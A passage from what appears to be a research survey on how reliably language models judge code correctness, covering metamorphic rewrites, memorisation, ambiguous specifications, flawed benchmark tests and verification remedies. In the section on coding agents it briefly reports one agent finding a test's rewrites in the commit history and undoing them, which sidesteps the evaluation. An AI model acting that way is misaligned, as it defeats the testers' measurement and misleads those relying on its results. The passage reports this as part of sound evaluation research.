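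On Defects4J, an old and widely used collection of bugs, every model's success rate fell after the rewrites, by between about 4 percentage points (GPT-4o) and 16 (Llama 3.1). Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired one bug in all ten attempts before the rewrite but failed in all ten after it, which is hard to attribute to noise. Three of the models were also tested on GitBug-Java, whose bugs date from 2023, close to the end of those models' training data. Claude and GPT-4o did no worse there after the rewrites. GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell by 9 points, but this could be chance, because it was compared on only 15 bugs (Claude was compared on 37 and GPT-4o on 17).

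For four downloadable models, De Koning and colleagues also measured how predictable the original code was to each model, since high predictability can mean that the model may have seen the code in training. All four had their largest losses on the 20% of bugs with the most predictable code. For three of them, losses grew again on the least predictable code, so memorisation is probably not the only cause.

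The researchers counted only bugs that a model had repaired at least once in their original form. This selection favours lucky successes, as it did in the experiment by Crupi and colleagues, but the researchers also applied it to GitBug-Java, where the performance of two of the three models did not decline.

Memorisation could also explain some of the flips in code judges' verdicts. Suppose a judge accepts HumanEval's reference solution for a task but rejects an equivalent version that uses a `while` loop. The loop may have misled the judge into reporting a boundary error. Or the judge may have accepted the reference solution only because its training data included that solution alongside the task description. In that case, the judge couldn't have relied on memory to assess the rewrite, and the rejection would show how it treats unfamiliar solutions to the task.

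The rejection is false whether or not memory produced the acceptance. But if it did, the benchmark score overstates how well the judge would do even on private code written in the same style as the reference solutions.

A tester could distinguish between the causes by rewriting both published solutions and programs written after the judge's training ended. The judge should switch from accept to reject more often on the published solutions if memory is responsible, and at similar rates on both groups if it is reacting to the loops. The two groups must be about equally difficult, which was not true of De Koning's benchmarks, because most of the bugs in GitBug-Java were too hard for any of the models.

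Recent judges remember code that they review. Shen and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 descriptions of known Django bugs, without any code, and asked it to write the official fixes. It reproduced 67% of the changed lines that did not appear in the descriptions. Other instances of Opus then read its reviews and flagged 107 of the 270 as having relied on memory of the fix. Opus accepted 71% of the faulty patches in the flagged reviews and 46% in the rest. Memory may make a judge more lenient, but the difficulty of the patches could also explain the difference. False rejections were rare in both groups.

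### Agents that can run the code

Coding agents can run a project's tests, so they can find and correct their own misreadings. In the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, Drăgoi (2026) tested two agents on 25 tasks from two Java projects. Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and Codex used GPT-5.1-codex. Each agent tried every task ten times in the original project and ten times in each of three rewritten versions. The first version had about 900 new names per task. The second also had restructured control flow, and the third had reordered methods as well.

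The table shows the change in the average score, which is the percentage of tests passed, and how much the score typically varied between identical runs.

| Agent | New names | Also control flow | Also method order | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | +2.6 | +1.6 | +2.1 | 3.6 |
| Codex | −0.3 | +1.3 | +0.1 | 10.6 |

None of these average changes was statistically significant. Most of the differences came from a few runs in which the code did not compile. Among the other runs, every average was within 0.3 points of the original. Drăgoi also tested whether the scores on each task stayed within 2.5 points of the original. They did for 19 of 25 tasks with Claude Code and 13 of 24 with Codex, and the results for the remaining tasks were too noisy to tell.

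Drăgoi concludes that the agents are most likely robust in practice, but that the noise makes this impossible to prove. The rewrites were also fairly mild, since the new names were plausible synonyms and the renaming covered only the files involved in the solution and those closely connected to them.

As a contrast, Drăgoi cites work by Orvalho and Kwiatkowska in which rewrites reduced Gemini 3's accuracy at predicting outputs by up to 70%. Spiess and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro lost only about three points. Results for models without tools evidently depend heavily on the rewrites and the set-up, so they are an unreliable baseline for measuring how much tools help.

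Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found some harm in a larger experiment, reported in *A Jagged Frontier*. They combined four models with two agent programs and gave them 54 tasks, with 20 runs on the original project and one run on each of 20 rewrites. Success rates fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark, and 6 of the declines were statistically significant. The largest decline was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5, and three tasks accounted for about two thirds of it. Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points with one agent program and 5.5 with the other on the same benchmark. A judge's stability may likewise depend on both its tools and its model.

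For agents that look for security flaws, *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) also reports that natural rewrites cause trouble.

Mahmud and colleagues chose one run per rewrite for a reason that applies equally to judges. Suppose a tester can afford R verdicts on one program and judges each rewrite K times. Let σ² be the variance in the probability of acceptance between rewrites, and ν the average variance between repeated verdicts on the same rewrite. Then:

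> variance of the estimated acceptance rate = (Kσ² + ν) / R

A tester who can collect 20 verdicts and wants to estimate the average acceptance rate as precisely as possible should collect one verdict on each of 20 different rewrites. Showing that one particular rewrite misleads the judge still requires repeated verdicts on that rewrite.

### From agents to judges that run code

These experiments make it plausible that a judge with tools would be harder to mislead with renamed identifiers or a rewritten loop, since it can run the program rather than only read it. They do not show how often such a judge would reject correct code. An agent that misreads a project still succeeds if its final patch passes the tests, whereas a judge that misreads a program may have no later test result to correct its verdict.

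An agent can also succeed even when it mistakes correct code for faulty code. Mahmud and colleagues read 20 records of agent runs and found that agents sometimes "fixed" the harmless rewrites while making their patches. If the tests still passed, the run counted as a success. A judge that made the same mistake might have rejected the code. In another case, an agent using Kimi K2.5 ran a test, wrongly blamed its failure on a harmless rewrite of some text in the code, and submitted an incorrect patch without looking further.

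One agent found the rewrites in the project's commit history and undid them before finishing its patch. Testers who give a judge access to a whole project should therefore leave the rewrites out of the commit history, or the judge may assess the original code.

Running a program also shows only what it does, not what the specification requires. The Claude 5.5 reviewers that objected to behaviour that the official fix shares could have observed that behaviour accurately in their tests and still been wrong to object.

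## Ambiguous specifications and incomplete tests

A judge can work out exactly what a program does and still have no clear right verdict to give, because the specification may allow more than one behaviour. Take the task "return the second largest element of a list". For [5, 5, 3], the answer could be 5, because a 5 comes second when the numbers run from largest to smallest. It could also be 3, the second largest of the two different values in the list. A programmer might write either of these functions:

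```python
def by_position(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[-2]

def by_value(numbers):
    return sorted(set(numbers))[-2]
```

Both functions sort the numbers in ascending order and return the second from the end. The only difference is that `by_value` first turns the list into a set, which removes repeats.

| Input | `by_position` | `by_value` |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 4, 2] | 2 | 2 |
| [5, 5, 3] | 5 | 3 |
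| [5, 5] | 5 | crashes |
| [] | crashes | crashes |

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, call a description ambiguous only if two plausible readings require different outputs for some input. Here [5, 5, 3] is such an input. One reading requires 5 and the other 3, so no program is correct under both.

The empty list raises a different problem, because the description does not define the response to a list with fewer than two numbers. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) calls a description incomplete if it does not define the response to every possible class of input.

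A few words can settle both points. HumanEval has a similar task about the second smallest element, and the software company MacPaw has published a Swift version. Its description tells the programmer to return `nil`, Swift's "no value", if there is no such element, and its examples give `nil` for both [] and [1, 1]. The second example shows that duplicates don't count separately, since otherwise the answer would be 1. MBPP's one-sentence descriptions leave more unspecified, which may partly explain why all five of Jin and Chen's judges rejected more correct programs from MBPP than from HumanEval when asked only for a verdict, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

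### A judge that always takes one reading

Suppose a judge always assumes that repeats don't count. It rejects `by_position` and points out that the function returns 5 for [5, 5, 3]. A tester then renames the variable, sorts in descending order, or replaces the sort with a loop. Every version still returns 5, so the judge rejects them all. Its flip rate is zero and it passes the invariance test, just as Judge A did.

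Whether these rejections are false depends on what the task's author wanted. They are all false if repeats count and all right if repeats don't count. If the author never thought about repeats, `by_position` is a defensible solution, and the judge has made a decision that the author should have made. Some of the "added requirement" objections that Jin and Chen counted may be of this kind. Unstated choices can also lead to false acceptances, and Crupi and colleagues traced 27% of those to ambiguous descriptions.

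An ambiguous specification can also cause mutants to be mislabeled. Inserting `set()` into `by_position` changes the output for [5, 5, 3], so a mutation tool would record the edit as a bug. A judge that takes the specification to mean distinct values would reject the original and accept the mutant. If the specification's author did mean distinct values, a tester would be wrong to count those verdicts as two errors.

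### A judge that switches between readings

Another judge might count repeats in one conversation and ignore them in the next. It could then accept `by_position` and reject a rewrite of it, and each verdict would be correct under the reading the judge used. Zheng and colleagues state that a violated metamorphic relation indicates a fault even when nobody can check the individual outputs. For a code judge, that holds only if the specification has one meaning. Here the judge has in effect assessed the two programs against different specifications.

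Even when the specification is ambiguous, the judge's error rate is at least half the flip rate, because one verdict in each flipped pair is wrong under either reading. The wrong verdict is the rejection if repeats count and the acceptance if they don't, so someone has to choose a reading before anyone can tally the false rejections.

Suppose the judge counts repeats 70% of the time and makes no other mistakes. If rewriting `by_position` doesn't affect whether the judge counts repeats, two verdicts on the function will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), with or without a rewrite in between. The excess flip rate is then zero, and subtracting repeat noise removes these flips from the estimate. But a variable called `ranking` might lead the judge to count repeats, and one called `values` might lead it to ignore them. If a rewrite influences the judge in this way, the excess will be above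 zero even though the judge understood every line of code.

Ambiguity makes models less consistent when they write code. Yang and colleagues rewrote the descriptions of HumanEval's 164 tasks in four ways, making a word, the grammar or a phrase ambiguous, or leaving out a detail. They had each model write five programs per description and measured how often two of the five gave different test results. For GPT-4, the rate rose from 14.1% with the original descriptions to 28.3% with the ambiguous ones, and for DeepSeek-V3 it rose from 6.8% to 17.5%. About half of GPT-4's disagreement was therefore present before the descriptions were changed.

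If a judge's verdicts are unstable for several unrelated solutions to one task but stable for other tasks, that task's description is the first thing a tester should check.

### Inputs that the specification leaves out

Here is another way to find the second largest element, counting repeats:

```python
def one_pass(numbers):
    first = second = float("-inf")
    for n in numbers:
        if n > first:
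            first, second = n, first
        elif n > second:
            second = n
    return second
```

`one_pass` goes through the list once and keeps the two largest numbers so far. It returns the same result as `by_position` on every list of two or more integers. On an empty list, `by_position` crashes, while `one_pass` returns minus infinity.

Testers can disagree about whether `one_pass` is a semantics-preserving rewrite of `by_position`, because the specification doesn't make clear whether it covers the empty list. If a judge accepts `one_pass` and rejects `by_position` for crashing, one tester will record a false rejection, while another will say that the judge detected a real difference between the programs.

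It is safer to use only rewrites that behave the same as the original on every input, including inputs that cause a crash. Here, adding a check to `one_pass` that raises the same error for short lists would make the two programs equivalent, but it would not settle whether a judge may reject both for crashing.

The alternative is to write the limits on inputs into the task. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) adds conditions such as `assert n > 0` to 83 of HumanEval's 164 tasks, to exclude inputs for which the description defines no behaviour.

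### When correct programs disagree

Metamorphic prompt testing applies the invariance idea to models that write code, and it depends even more heavily on clear descriptions. Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing*, assume that correct programs for the same task behave alike, whereas faulty ones may differ. Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes a program from the original description.
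2. It paraphrases the description several times and writes a program from each paraphrase.
3. A testing tool generates 20 inputs, and every program runs on all of them.
4. The method reports the original program as faulty if more than half of the others differ from it on at least one input.

GPT-4's programs for HumanEval's 164 tasks included 24 faulty ones and 140 correct ones. With five paraphrases, the method flagged 18 of the faulty programs and 12 of the correct ones.

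| Version of the method | Faulty programs caught | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five paraphrases, majority must differ | 75.0% | 8.6% |
| Same description five times, majority must differ | 58.3% | 7.1% |
| Five paraphrases, any difference counts | 83.3% | 22.1% |

Much of the method's success therefore came from simply running the model again. A later version, which the two researchers presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in April 2026, caught 70.6% of GPT-4o's faulty programs and flagged 6.1% of the correct ones.

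Their example of a false alarm seems to result from ambiguity. HumanEval's task 26 asks for a function that removes all elements occurring more than once, so [1, 2, 2, 3] becomes [1, 3]. One of the paraphrases asks instead to "eliminate any duplicate integers". Many programmers would take that to mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3]. If most paraphrases lead to programs that keep one copy, the method will flag a correct original program.

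Wang and Zhu instead think that the paraphrases were too similar to one another, so a mistake on one recurred on the rest. That may also be true, but Yang and colleagues independently classify a very similar wording of this task, "remove duplicate occurrences", as ambiguous. They show that [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5] becomes [1, 3, 5] under one reading and [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] under the other.

Two programs can disagree because each is correct under a different reading of the specification. If they share a misreading, they can agree, and the method misses the error. Wang and Zhu found that most of the faults they missed followed this pattern, with GPT-4 writing the same wrong program for near-identical paraphrases.

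### Models rarely ask what a task means

A person who noticed the problem with [5, 5, 3] could ask the author about it, but models usually choose a reading and continue. In *HumanEvalComm*, Wu and Fard (2024) made HumanEval's descriptions ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete and let models ask questions before writing code. More than 60% of the replies contained code and no question. Wu and Fard also found it hard to make a description ambiguous without changing its examples, because the examples often showed the intended behaviour. They had to add wrong alternatives, such as "sort the array (descendingly or ascendingly)".

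Newer models do little better. For *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), Fang, Li and colleagues deleted one to three necessary details from each of 419 programming-contest tasks. A model could ask one question at a time and received a missing detail if it asked about it. Recovering all the missing details took about 1.6 questions per task on average. GPT-5 asked 0.7, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.3 without extended reasoning and slightly fewer with it. GPT-5 solved 52.5% of the tasks with full descriptions but 41.1% when it had to ask for the missing details.

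Success also depended on what kind of detail was missing. Three of the models tested without extended reasoning always asked about missing rules for rounding and precision. When the specification lacked a rule for comparing items, such as how to break a tie, the best of these models asked the right question only 12.5% of the time. How to treat the two 5s in [5, 5, 3] is a very similar question.

These models were writing code, whereas a judge is given a program, which may draw attention to the gap in the specification. But if judges behave similarly, they will tend to choose one reading without mentioning it, and an invariance test cannot detect this.

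### Tests as partial specifications

Benchmarks avoid arguments about the wording of a task description by counting a program as correct if it passes the tests and faulty if it fails. The tests then act as a second specification, which covers only the tested inputs and fixes one reading of anything the description left open.

Liu and colleagues showed in 2023 how much HumanEval's tests missed. Their tool, EvalPlus, had ChatGPT write about 30 starting inputs for each task and altered them to produce around a thousand more. It then compared each program's outputs with those of a carefully rewritten reference solution. The average number of tests per task rose from under 10 to 764. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about 20 of its programs had passed the old tests despite being wrong. Across the 26 models tested, pass rates fell by up to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each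 model had. The larger test sets remain in use, for example in *CodeChat-Eval* (2026).

This affects the results for metamorphic prompt testing, since Wang and Zhu labelled GPT-4's programs with HumanEval's original tests. Some of their 12 false alarms may have been real faults.

EvalPlus also exposed defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One of the faulty solutions, a date checker, rejected 31 December because it was missing a pair of brackets.

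A judge is right to reject a faulty reference solution, but a benchmark that labels the solution correct counts this as a false rejection. In Jin and Chen's 2026 study, GPT-4o rejected 43 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions with the shortest prompt. If the study used the original solutions and GPT-4o rejected all 15 that give wrong results, its corrected false rejection rate was 28 in 149, or 18.8% instead of 26.2%. With the longest prompt, the same correction only lowers the rate from 73.2% to 70.5%. Faulty reference solutions therefore can't explain why the longer prompt made GPT-4o so much stricter.

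### Audits of SWE-bench Verified

Larger benchmarks have the same weaknesses. SWE-bench takes its tasks from real problem reports, called issues, in open-source Python projects. A model has to write a patch that passes tests from the developers' own fix. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* listed overly specific tests and vague issues among the benchmark's problems. Experts reviewed 1,699 tasks and kept 500 for the new version, SWE-bench Verified.

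Some of the remaining tests were too weak. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined three tools' patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. When they ran all of the developers' tests instead of only the selected test files, 7.8% of the patches failed. They also had a model write tests to find differences in behaviour, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently from the official fix on at least one of these tests.

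The researchers then read a sample of 77 patches that behaved differently. They found 22 that were certainly wrong and 4 that were certainly correct. They could not decide on the other 51, because the issue did not specify the behaviour in question. In one issue, for example, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when saving a figure to a file. A patch fixed the crash, but the reloaded figure lost the link to its drawing surface, whereas the official fix kept that link. The issue did not specify whether the link should be kept.

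From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of all passing patches were wrong. If every undecided patch were also wrong, the figure would be roughly 30%, so most of the uncertainty comes from the wording of the issues.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reported a figure between the two. It used GPT-5 to write stronger tests, partly by inventing plausible but wrong patches and adding tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from 30 leading agents, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

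Yu and colleagues treat all these patches as wrong, which is debatable in some cases. One issue asked Django's developers to pass a database password to another program in a different way. The new tests rejected 25 patches that failed when the password was a number instead of text, but the paper's summary of the issue does not mention such passwords. The researchers also had to correct the stronger tests for 53 of the 500 tasks, because those tests initially required details specific to the official fix.

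The original tests could also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

| Problem found | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never gives |
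| Tests check behaviour that the description omits | 18.8% | The tests cover three repairs to a mathematical function, but the description mentions one |
| Other problems | 5.1% | |

Of the audited tasks, 59.4% had serious flaws. OpenAI had chosen tasks that were hard for a model, so the share in the whole benchmark is probably lower, but the roughly 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of its 500 tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later audited SWE-bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated review with human supervision found 200 broken tasks out of 731, and a separate group of engineers found 249. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation.

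### What wrong labels do to a false rejection rate

Weak tests usually make a judge look harsher than it is, because they let some faulty programs count as correct. Let w be the share of faulty programs among those that passed the tests, f the judge's true false rejection rate, and r the share of those faulty programs that it rejects. Then:

> measured false rejection rate = (1 − w) × f + w × r

Suppose 20% of the programs that passed the tests are faulty, as Yu and colleagues found for patches. A judge that rejects 10% of the correct programs and 60% of the faulty ones will have a measured false rejection rate of 8% + 12% = 20%, twice its true rate of 10%. A judge that never makes a mistake will also have a measured rate of 20%. The better a judge is at finding faults that the tests missed, the more the benchmark overstates its false rejection rate.

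Strict tests can hide false rejections by labeling correct programs as faulty. Suppose 900 correct programs pass the tests and another 100 fail because they follow a different but reasonable reading of the specification. The judge rejects 90 of the 900 and 60 of the 100. The measured false rejection rate is 10%, but the true rate is 150 in 1,000, or 15%. For the group of 100, the benchmark counts the judge's 60 rejections as correct and its 40 acceptances as false acceptances.

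The bias goes this way only if the judge tends to share the interpretation built into the tests. A model that remembers the official fix may well share it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, while writing a patch, recalled a parameter from Django's release notes. The tests required this parameter, but the description did not. A judge with the same memory could reject a reasonable patch for lacking the parameter, and its verdict would count as correct because the patch would also fail the tests.

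A flipped verdict shows that a judge is inconsistent even if the tests mislabelled the program, but deciding which verdict was wrong requires a correct label. If a judge accepts a faulty program that passed weak tests and then rejects a rewrite of it, the tester will record a hidden false rejection, although the judge actually corrected a false acceptance. Each rewrite also inherits the original program's label, so ten rewrites of one mislabelled program can add ten errors to the count.

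### Stating each reading

The most direct repair is to write out the possible readings and check that the verdict follows them. For the second largest element, a tester can give the judge two versions of the specification, each with an example. The correct verdicts are then clear:

| Specification | `by_position` | `by_value` |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats count, so [5, 5, 3] gives 5 | Accept | Reject |
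| Repeats don't count, so [5, 5, 3] gives 3 | Reject | Accept |

If a judge gets all four right but rejects `by_position` under the original wording, it has read the code correctly and interpreted that wording to mean that repeats don't count. If it rejects `by_position` even when the specification says that repeats count, the rejection is false and ambiguous wording can't explain it. Rewriting the program could not have distinguished these two cases.

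The number of readings grows quickly, though. A function might respond to a short list by crashing, returning nothing or returning minus infinity. Combined with the two ways of treating repeats, that makes six possible specifications for a one-line task, and any reading the tester overlooks goes untested.

A more thorough approach is to write the specification in a formal language, so that a program can check it. *Djinnlang* (2026) proposes a language in which a specification must allow only one output for each valid input, unless the programmer makes an exception. That would rule out a specification that allows both 5 and 3 for the same input, but not one that requires 5 when the author wanted 3.

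Formal specifications also need checking against the original wording, because a proof can establish only that a program meets its specification, not that the specification is right. Models make mistakes in this check too. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex judged 527 formal specifications that it had written for programming-contest problems. It rejected 26 of the 336 that agreed with the problems' test cases and accepted 49 of the 191 that did not. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports an audit of formal specifications for real issues, in which nearly half of 500 attempts failed because the specification did not capture what the issue required.

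### A third verdict

A team could instead let the judge answer "underspecified". Wang and colleagues needed such a category themselves for 51 of their 77 patches, even with the official fix and all the tests in front of them. A reasonable rule would be:

- **Accept** if the program is correct under every plausible reading.
- **Reject** if it is correct under none.
- **Underspecified** if it is correct under some readings but not others.

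Under this rule, `by_position` and `by_value` are both underspecified, while a function that returns the smallest element is wrong on any reading. But a judge that applied the rule literally could never accept a solution to an ambiguous task, because no program satisfies two readings that require different outputs. Most everyday descriptions leave something open, even if only what to return for an empty list, so such a judge would hardly ever accept anything. The team has to tell the judge which gaps matter, for instance only those involving inputs that occur in practice.

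A judge that always answered "underspecified" would pass every invariance test. To catch it, a tester can change the specification and keep the program the same. Adding the example "[5, 5, 3] gives 5" should change the verdict on `by_position` from underspecified to accept. Fang and colleagues recorded the details they deleted from each task, so their benchmark could supply many pairs of specifications that differ only in those details.

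Older models were poor at recognising ambiguity when asked about it directly. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, Claude 3.5 often detected more than 96% of the ambiguous descriptions, but only about half of those it flagged were ambiguous. A model that flagged everything would do as well on an equal mix of clear and ambiguous descriptions. When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could either ask a question or write code, however, they asked too rarely. Extended reasoning may not fix this. *AbstentionBench* (2025), whose questions include maths problems with missing information, reports that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions. A team that adds a third verdict should therefore measure how often the judge uses it on both clear and vague specifications.

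### Citing the violated clause

Jin and Chen propose requiring a judge to cite the clause a program violates, which would help with some of these cases. A judge that rejects `by_position` for crashing on an empty list would have no clause to cite, because the task does not mention empty lists. The requirement should also expose objections based on conditions the judge has invented.

Requiring the judge to cite the specification would not settle how to treat repeated values, because a judge can cite the words "second largest element" to reject either `by_position` or `by_value`. The citation at least shows a reader which words are in dispute, especially if the judge must also give an input such as [5, 5, 3] and the expected output.

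Enforcing the requirement too literally will also block some correct rejections. Of the 22 patches Wang and colleagues found to be certainly wrong, half did what the issue asked but broke something else. In one issue, the mathematics library SymPy wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. The patch fixed this by skipping the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. The issue contains no clause against that, because its author took the existing check for granted. A judge of patches should therefore be allowed to cite the project's documentation and existing behaviour as well as the issue.

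## Remedies: running the code behind a rejection

Jin and Chen's remedy for overcorrection, the Fix-guided Verification Filter, runs the original program and the judge's fixed version and compares the results. A computer can do this automatically, whereas a person still has to decide whether a program violates a clause the judge cites.

### How the filter decides

The filter applies only when a judge has rejected a program and supplied a corrected version, as their longest prompt requires. If the judge accepts the program, the verdict stands. Otherwise, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's own tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the specification and its examples. The results determine the final verdict:

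| Original program | Fixed program | Interpretation | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | The fix was unnecessary | Accept |
| Passes | Fails | The fix broke working code | Accept |
| Fails | Passes | The fix repaired a real fault | Reject |
| Fails | Fails | The fix or the generated tests may be wrong | Judge again |

If both versions fail, the filter drops the generated tests and uses the benchmark's tests instead. The judge then reconsiders up to twice, with the failed tests as extra information. If this does not resolve the matter, the rejection stands.

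Suppose the judge rejects the correct `while` version of the function that adds up even numbers, with the explanation that the condition `i < len(numbers)` skips the last number. Its fix might be `i <= len(numbers) - 1`, which is equivalent. Both versions then pass every test, so the filter accepts the original. If the fix is instead `i <= len(numbers)`, it reads past the end of the list and crashes every time. The original passes and the fix fails, so the filter again accepts the original.

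A faulty generated test can let a false rejection stand. Suppose the judge rejects a function for not raising an error on an empty list, and GPT-4o writes a test that requires this error. The original returns 0 and fails the test, while the fix passes. The filter counts this as the repair of a real fault, so the false rejection stands. If GPT-4o instead miscalculates the expected output, giving 10 for [1, 2, 3, 4] when the answer is 6, both versions fail and the judge has to try again.

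### Results

The table shows the average share of correct programs that the five models rejected. For comparison, the first column gives the results for the same study's prompt that asks only for a verdict.

| Benchmark | Verdict only, no filter | Longest prompt, no filter | Longest prompt with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 34.2% | 54.8% | 16.3% |
| MBPP | 52.9% | 69.0% | 28.9% |
| QuixBugs | 38.5% | 51.0% | 24.0% |

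The filter lowered the false rejection rate for every model on every benchmark. Llama's rate on MBPP fell the most, from 90.8% to 23.6%. On HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected 78 fewer of the 164 correct programs and accepted only three more of the faulty ones.

False acceptances rose in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but never by more than 2.5 percentage points. Jin and Chen expected some increase, because a faulty program can pass a limited set of tests. They note that the problem is most visible on QuixBugs, where the tests are often shallow.

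Gemini's false acceptance rate fell by about a point on HumanEval and MBPP. The filter cannot have caused this, because it only turns rejections into acceptances. The rates before and after filtering therefore probably do not come from exactly the same initial verdicts, and differences of a point or two mean little.

The filter's advantage is smaller when it is compared with a simpler prompt that asks only for a verdict. Against that prompt, the filter roughly halved the average false rejection rate on HumanEval and cut it by less on the other two benchmarks. For GPT-4o, it made little difference on HumanEval (23.2% with the filter, 26.2% with the simple prompt), and the simple prompt did better on MBPP (35.9%, against 40.0% with the filter). Much of the filter's benefit for GPT-4o came from offsetting the extra false rejections caused by the longest prompt.

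### A gain that is partly built in

The correct programs in this experiment are benchmark reference solutions, which should pass the tests supplied with them. The filter accepts any program that passes the tests if the fix either fails or behaves the same as the original program. Much of the fall in false rejections is therefore due to the choice of programs.

A team with the benchmark's tests could also do better without a judge. If it ran them and accepted whatever passed, its false rejection rate on the reference solutions would be close to zero, not 16% to 29%. The false rejections that remain after the filter probably come from mistaken generated tests, fixes that the filter could not use, or judges that repeated their objection. Jin and Chen report only the overall rates, so the share from each cause is unknown.

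Code judges are most useful where no tests exist. In that case, the filter would have only its generated tests, and the experiment did not evaluate it with those alone. In the experiment by Moon and colleagues, Gemini rejected more correct code when it first wrote its own tests, but it could not run the code.

GPT-4o might also write tests that share the misreadings it makes as a judge, but the results show no clear sign of this. On HumanEval, GPT-4o wrote the tests for all three judges, and about a third of its false rejections survived the filter, the same as for Llama and Mistral. Jin and Chen still recommend using more than one source of tests.

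Part of the method should work even when the correct outputs are unknown. A real repair must change what the program does on at least one input that the specification covers. A tester can therefore run the original and the fix on thousands of generated inputs and compare the outputs. If the outputs always match, the fix does not support the rejection.

This comparison can expose a judge's error that rewriting the code would miss. A judge might report the same nonexistent boundary error in every version of a loop, so its verdict never changes, but its fix would still leave the outputs unchanged. The comparison cannot prove the program correct, because the judge may have identified a real fault and failed to repair it. It also does not help when the judge adds a requirement. A fix that raises an error for an empty list changes the behaviour, and somebody still has to decide whether the specification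 requires that.

### Using flips to decide what to check

A team can also use unstable verdicts to choose which programs to run or read, without needing the judge to propose a fix. The team gives the judge several equivalent versions of each program, accepts unanimous verdicts, and sends the rest to a person or a set of tests.

Suppose a team has 1,000 submissions, of which 900 are correct. The judge rejects 90 of the correct ones in every form and rejects each version of the other 810 with probability 0.2. It accepts 10 of the 100 faulty ones in every form and accepts each version of the other 90 with probability 0.1. Its false rejection rate on single verdicts is 28%, the same as GPT-4-turbo's on Java in the experiment by Crupi and colleagues. If the later checks are always right, the expected results are:

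| Procedure | Verdicts needed | Programs to check | False rejections left | False acceptances left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict, no checks | 1,000 | 0 | 252 | 19 |
| One verdict, check every rejection | 1,000 | 333 | 0 | 19 |
| Three versions of every program, check splits | 3,000 | 413 | 96 | 10 |
| Rewrite only rejected programs (two rewrites each), check splits | 1,666 | 171 | 96 | 19 |

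Rewriting every program is an inefficient way to reduce overcorrection here. It triples the number of verdicts, requires more checks than checking every rejection would, and still leaves 96 false rejections, though it does catch some false acceptances. Adding versions would increase the work, because with ten versions the judge would unanimously accept only about 87 of the 810 correct programs on which its verdicts vary.

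Rewriting only the rejected programs makes more sense. It cuts the number of checks from 333 to 171 but leaves 96 false rejections in place. A team might accept that if each check takes a person an hour, but not if it can run a good set of tests in seconds.

The judge, like Judge A, rejects 90 of those 96 programs in every form, so they would not be checked however many rewrites a team used. The team should also check a random sample of the unanimous rejections, which would show how many correct programs the trigger misses.

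The calculation treats the verdicts on different versions as independent, so some or all of the disagreement among them could be noise that would also appear if the judge saw the same program repeatedly. If it is all noise, judging the unchanged program three times would work just as well, without the risk that a rewrite breaks the program.

### Voting

Instead of checking split cases, a team could use the majority verdict. Whether this helps depends on how often the judge is wrong about a particular program. If it rejects each version of a correct program with probability 0.2, independently, a majority of five versions will be rejected only 6% of the time. With a probability of 0.6, this rises to 68%. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) describes the same effect when models write code, where a vote selects the most common answer even if it is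 wrong and a less common answer is correct.

No published study appears to have tested voting over rewrites with a judge that compares programs with a specification. In the closest work, Hort and colleagues tested voting with small models that detect security flaws. They combined each model's prediction on the original function with its predictions on the rewrites, but this failed.

| Method | VulBERTa accuracy | PLBART accuracy |
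|---|---|---|
| Original function only | 64.7% | 61.8% |
| Majority vote over original and rewrites | 51.4% | 48.1% |
| Average of the predicted probabilities | 52.5% | 50.8% |
| Best learned weighting | 52.3% | 59.2% |

About 54% of the functions in the dataset had no flaws, so a model that labelled every function safe would have beaten both majority votes. Rewriting the code changed about half of the models' predictions, so the votes carried little information. Voting could help more with judges that are steadier and more accurate on rewritten code, but this experiment gives no evidence of this.

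Other trials vary the judge and leave the code unchanged. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) formed juries of one to six downloadable models to assess SQL database queries. A jury accepted a query only if every member did. Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the faulty ones. Juries of four or five accepted few faulty queries but also fewer correct ones, because each extra member can veto a query.

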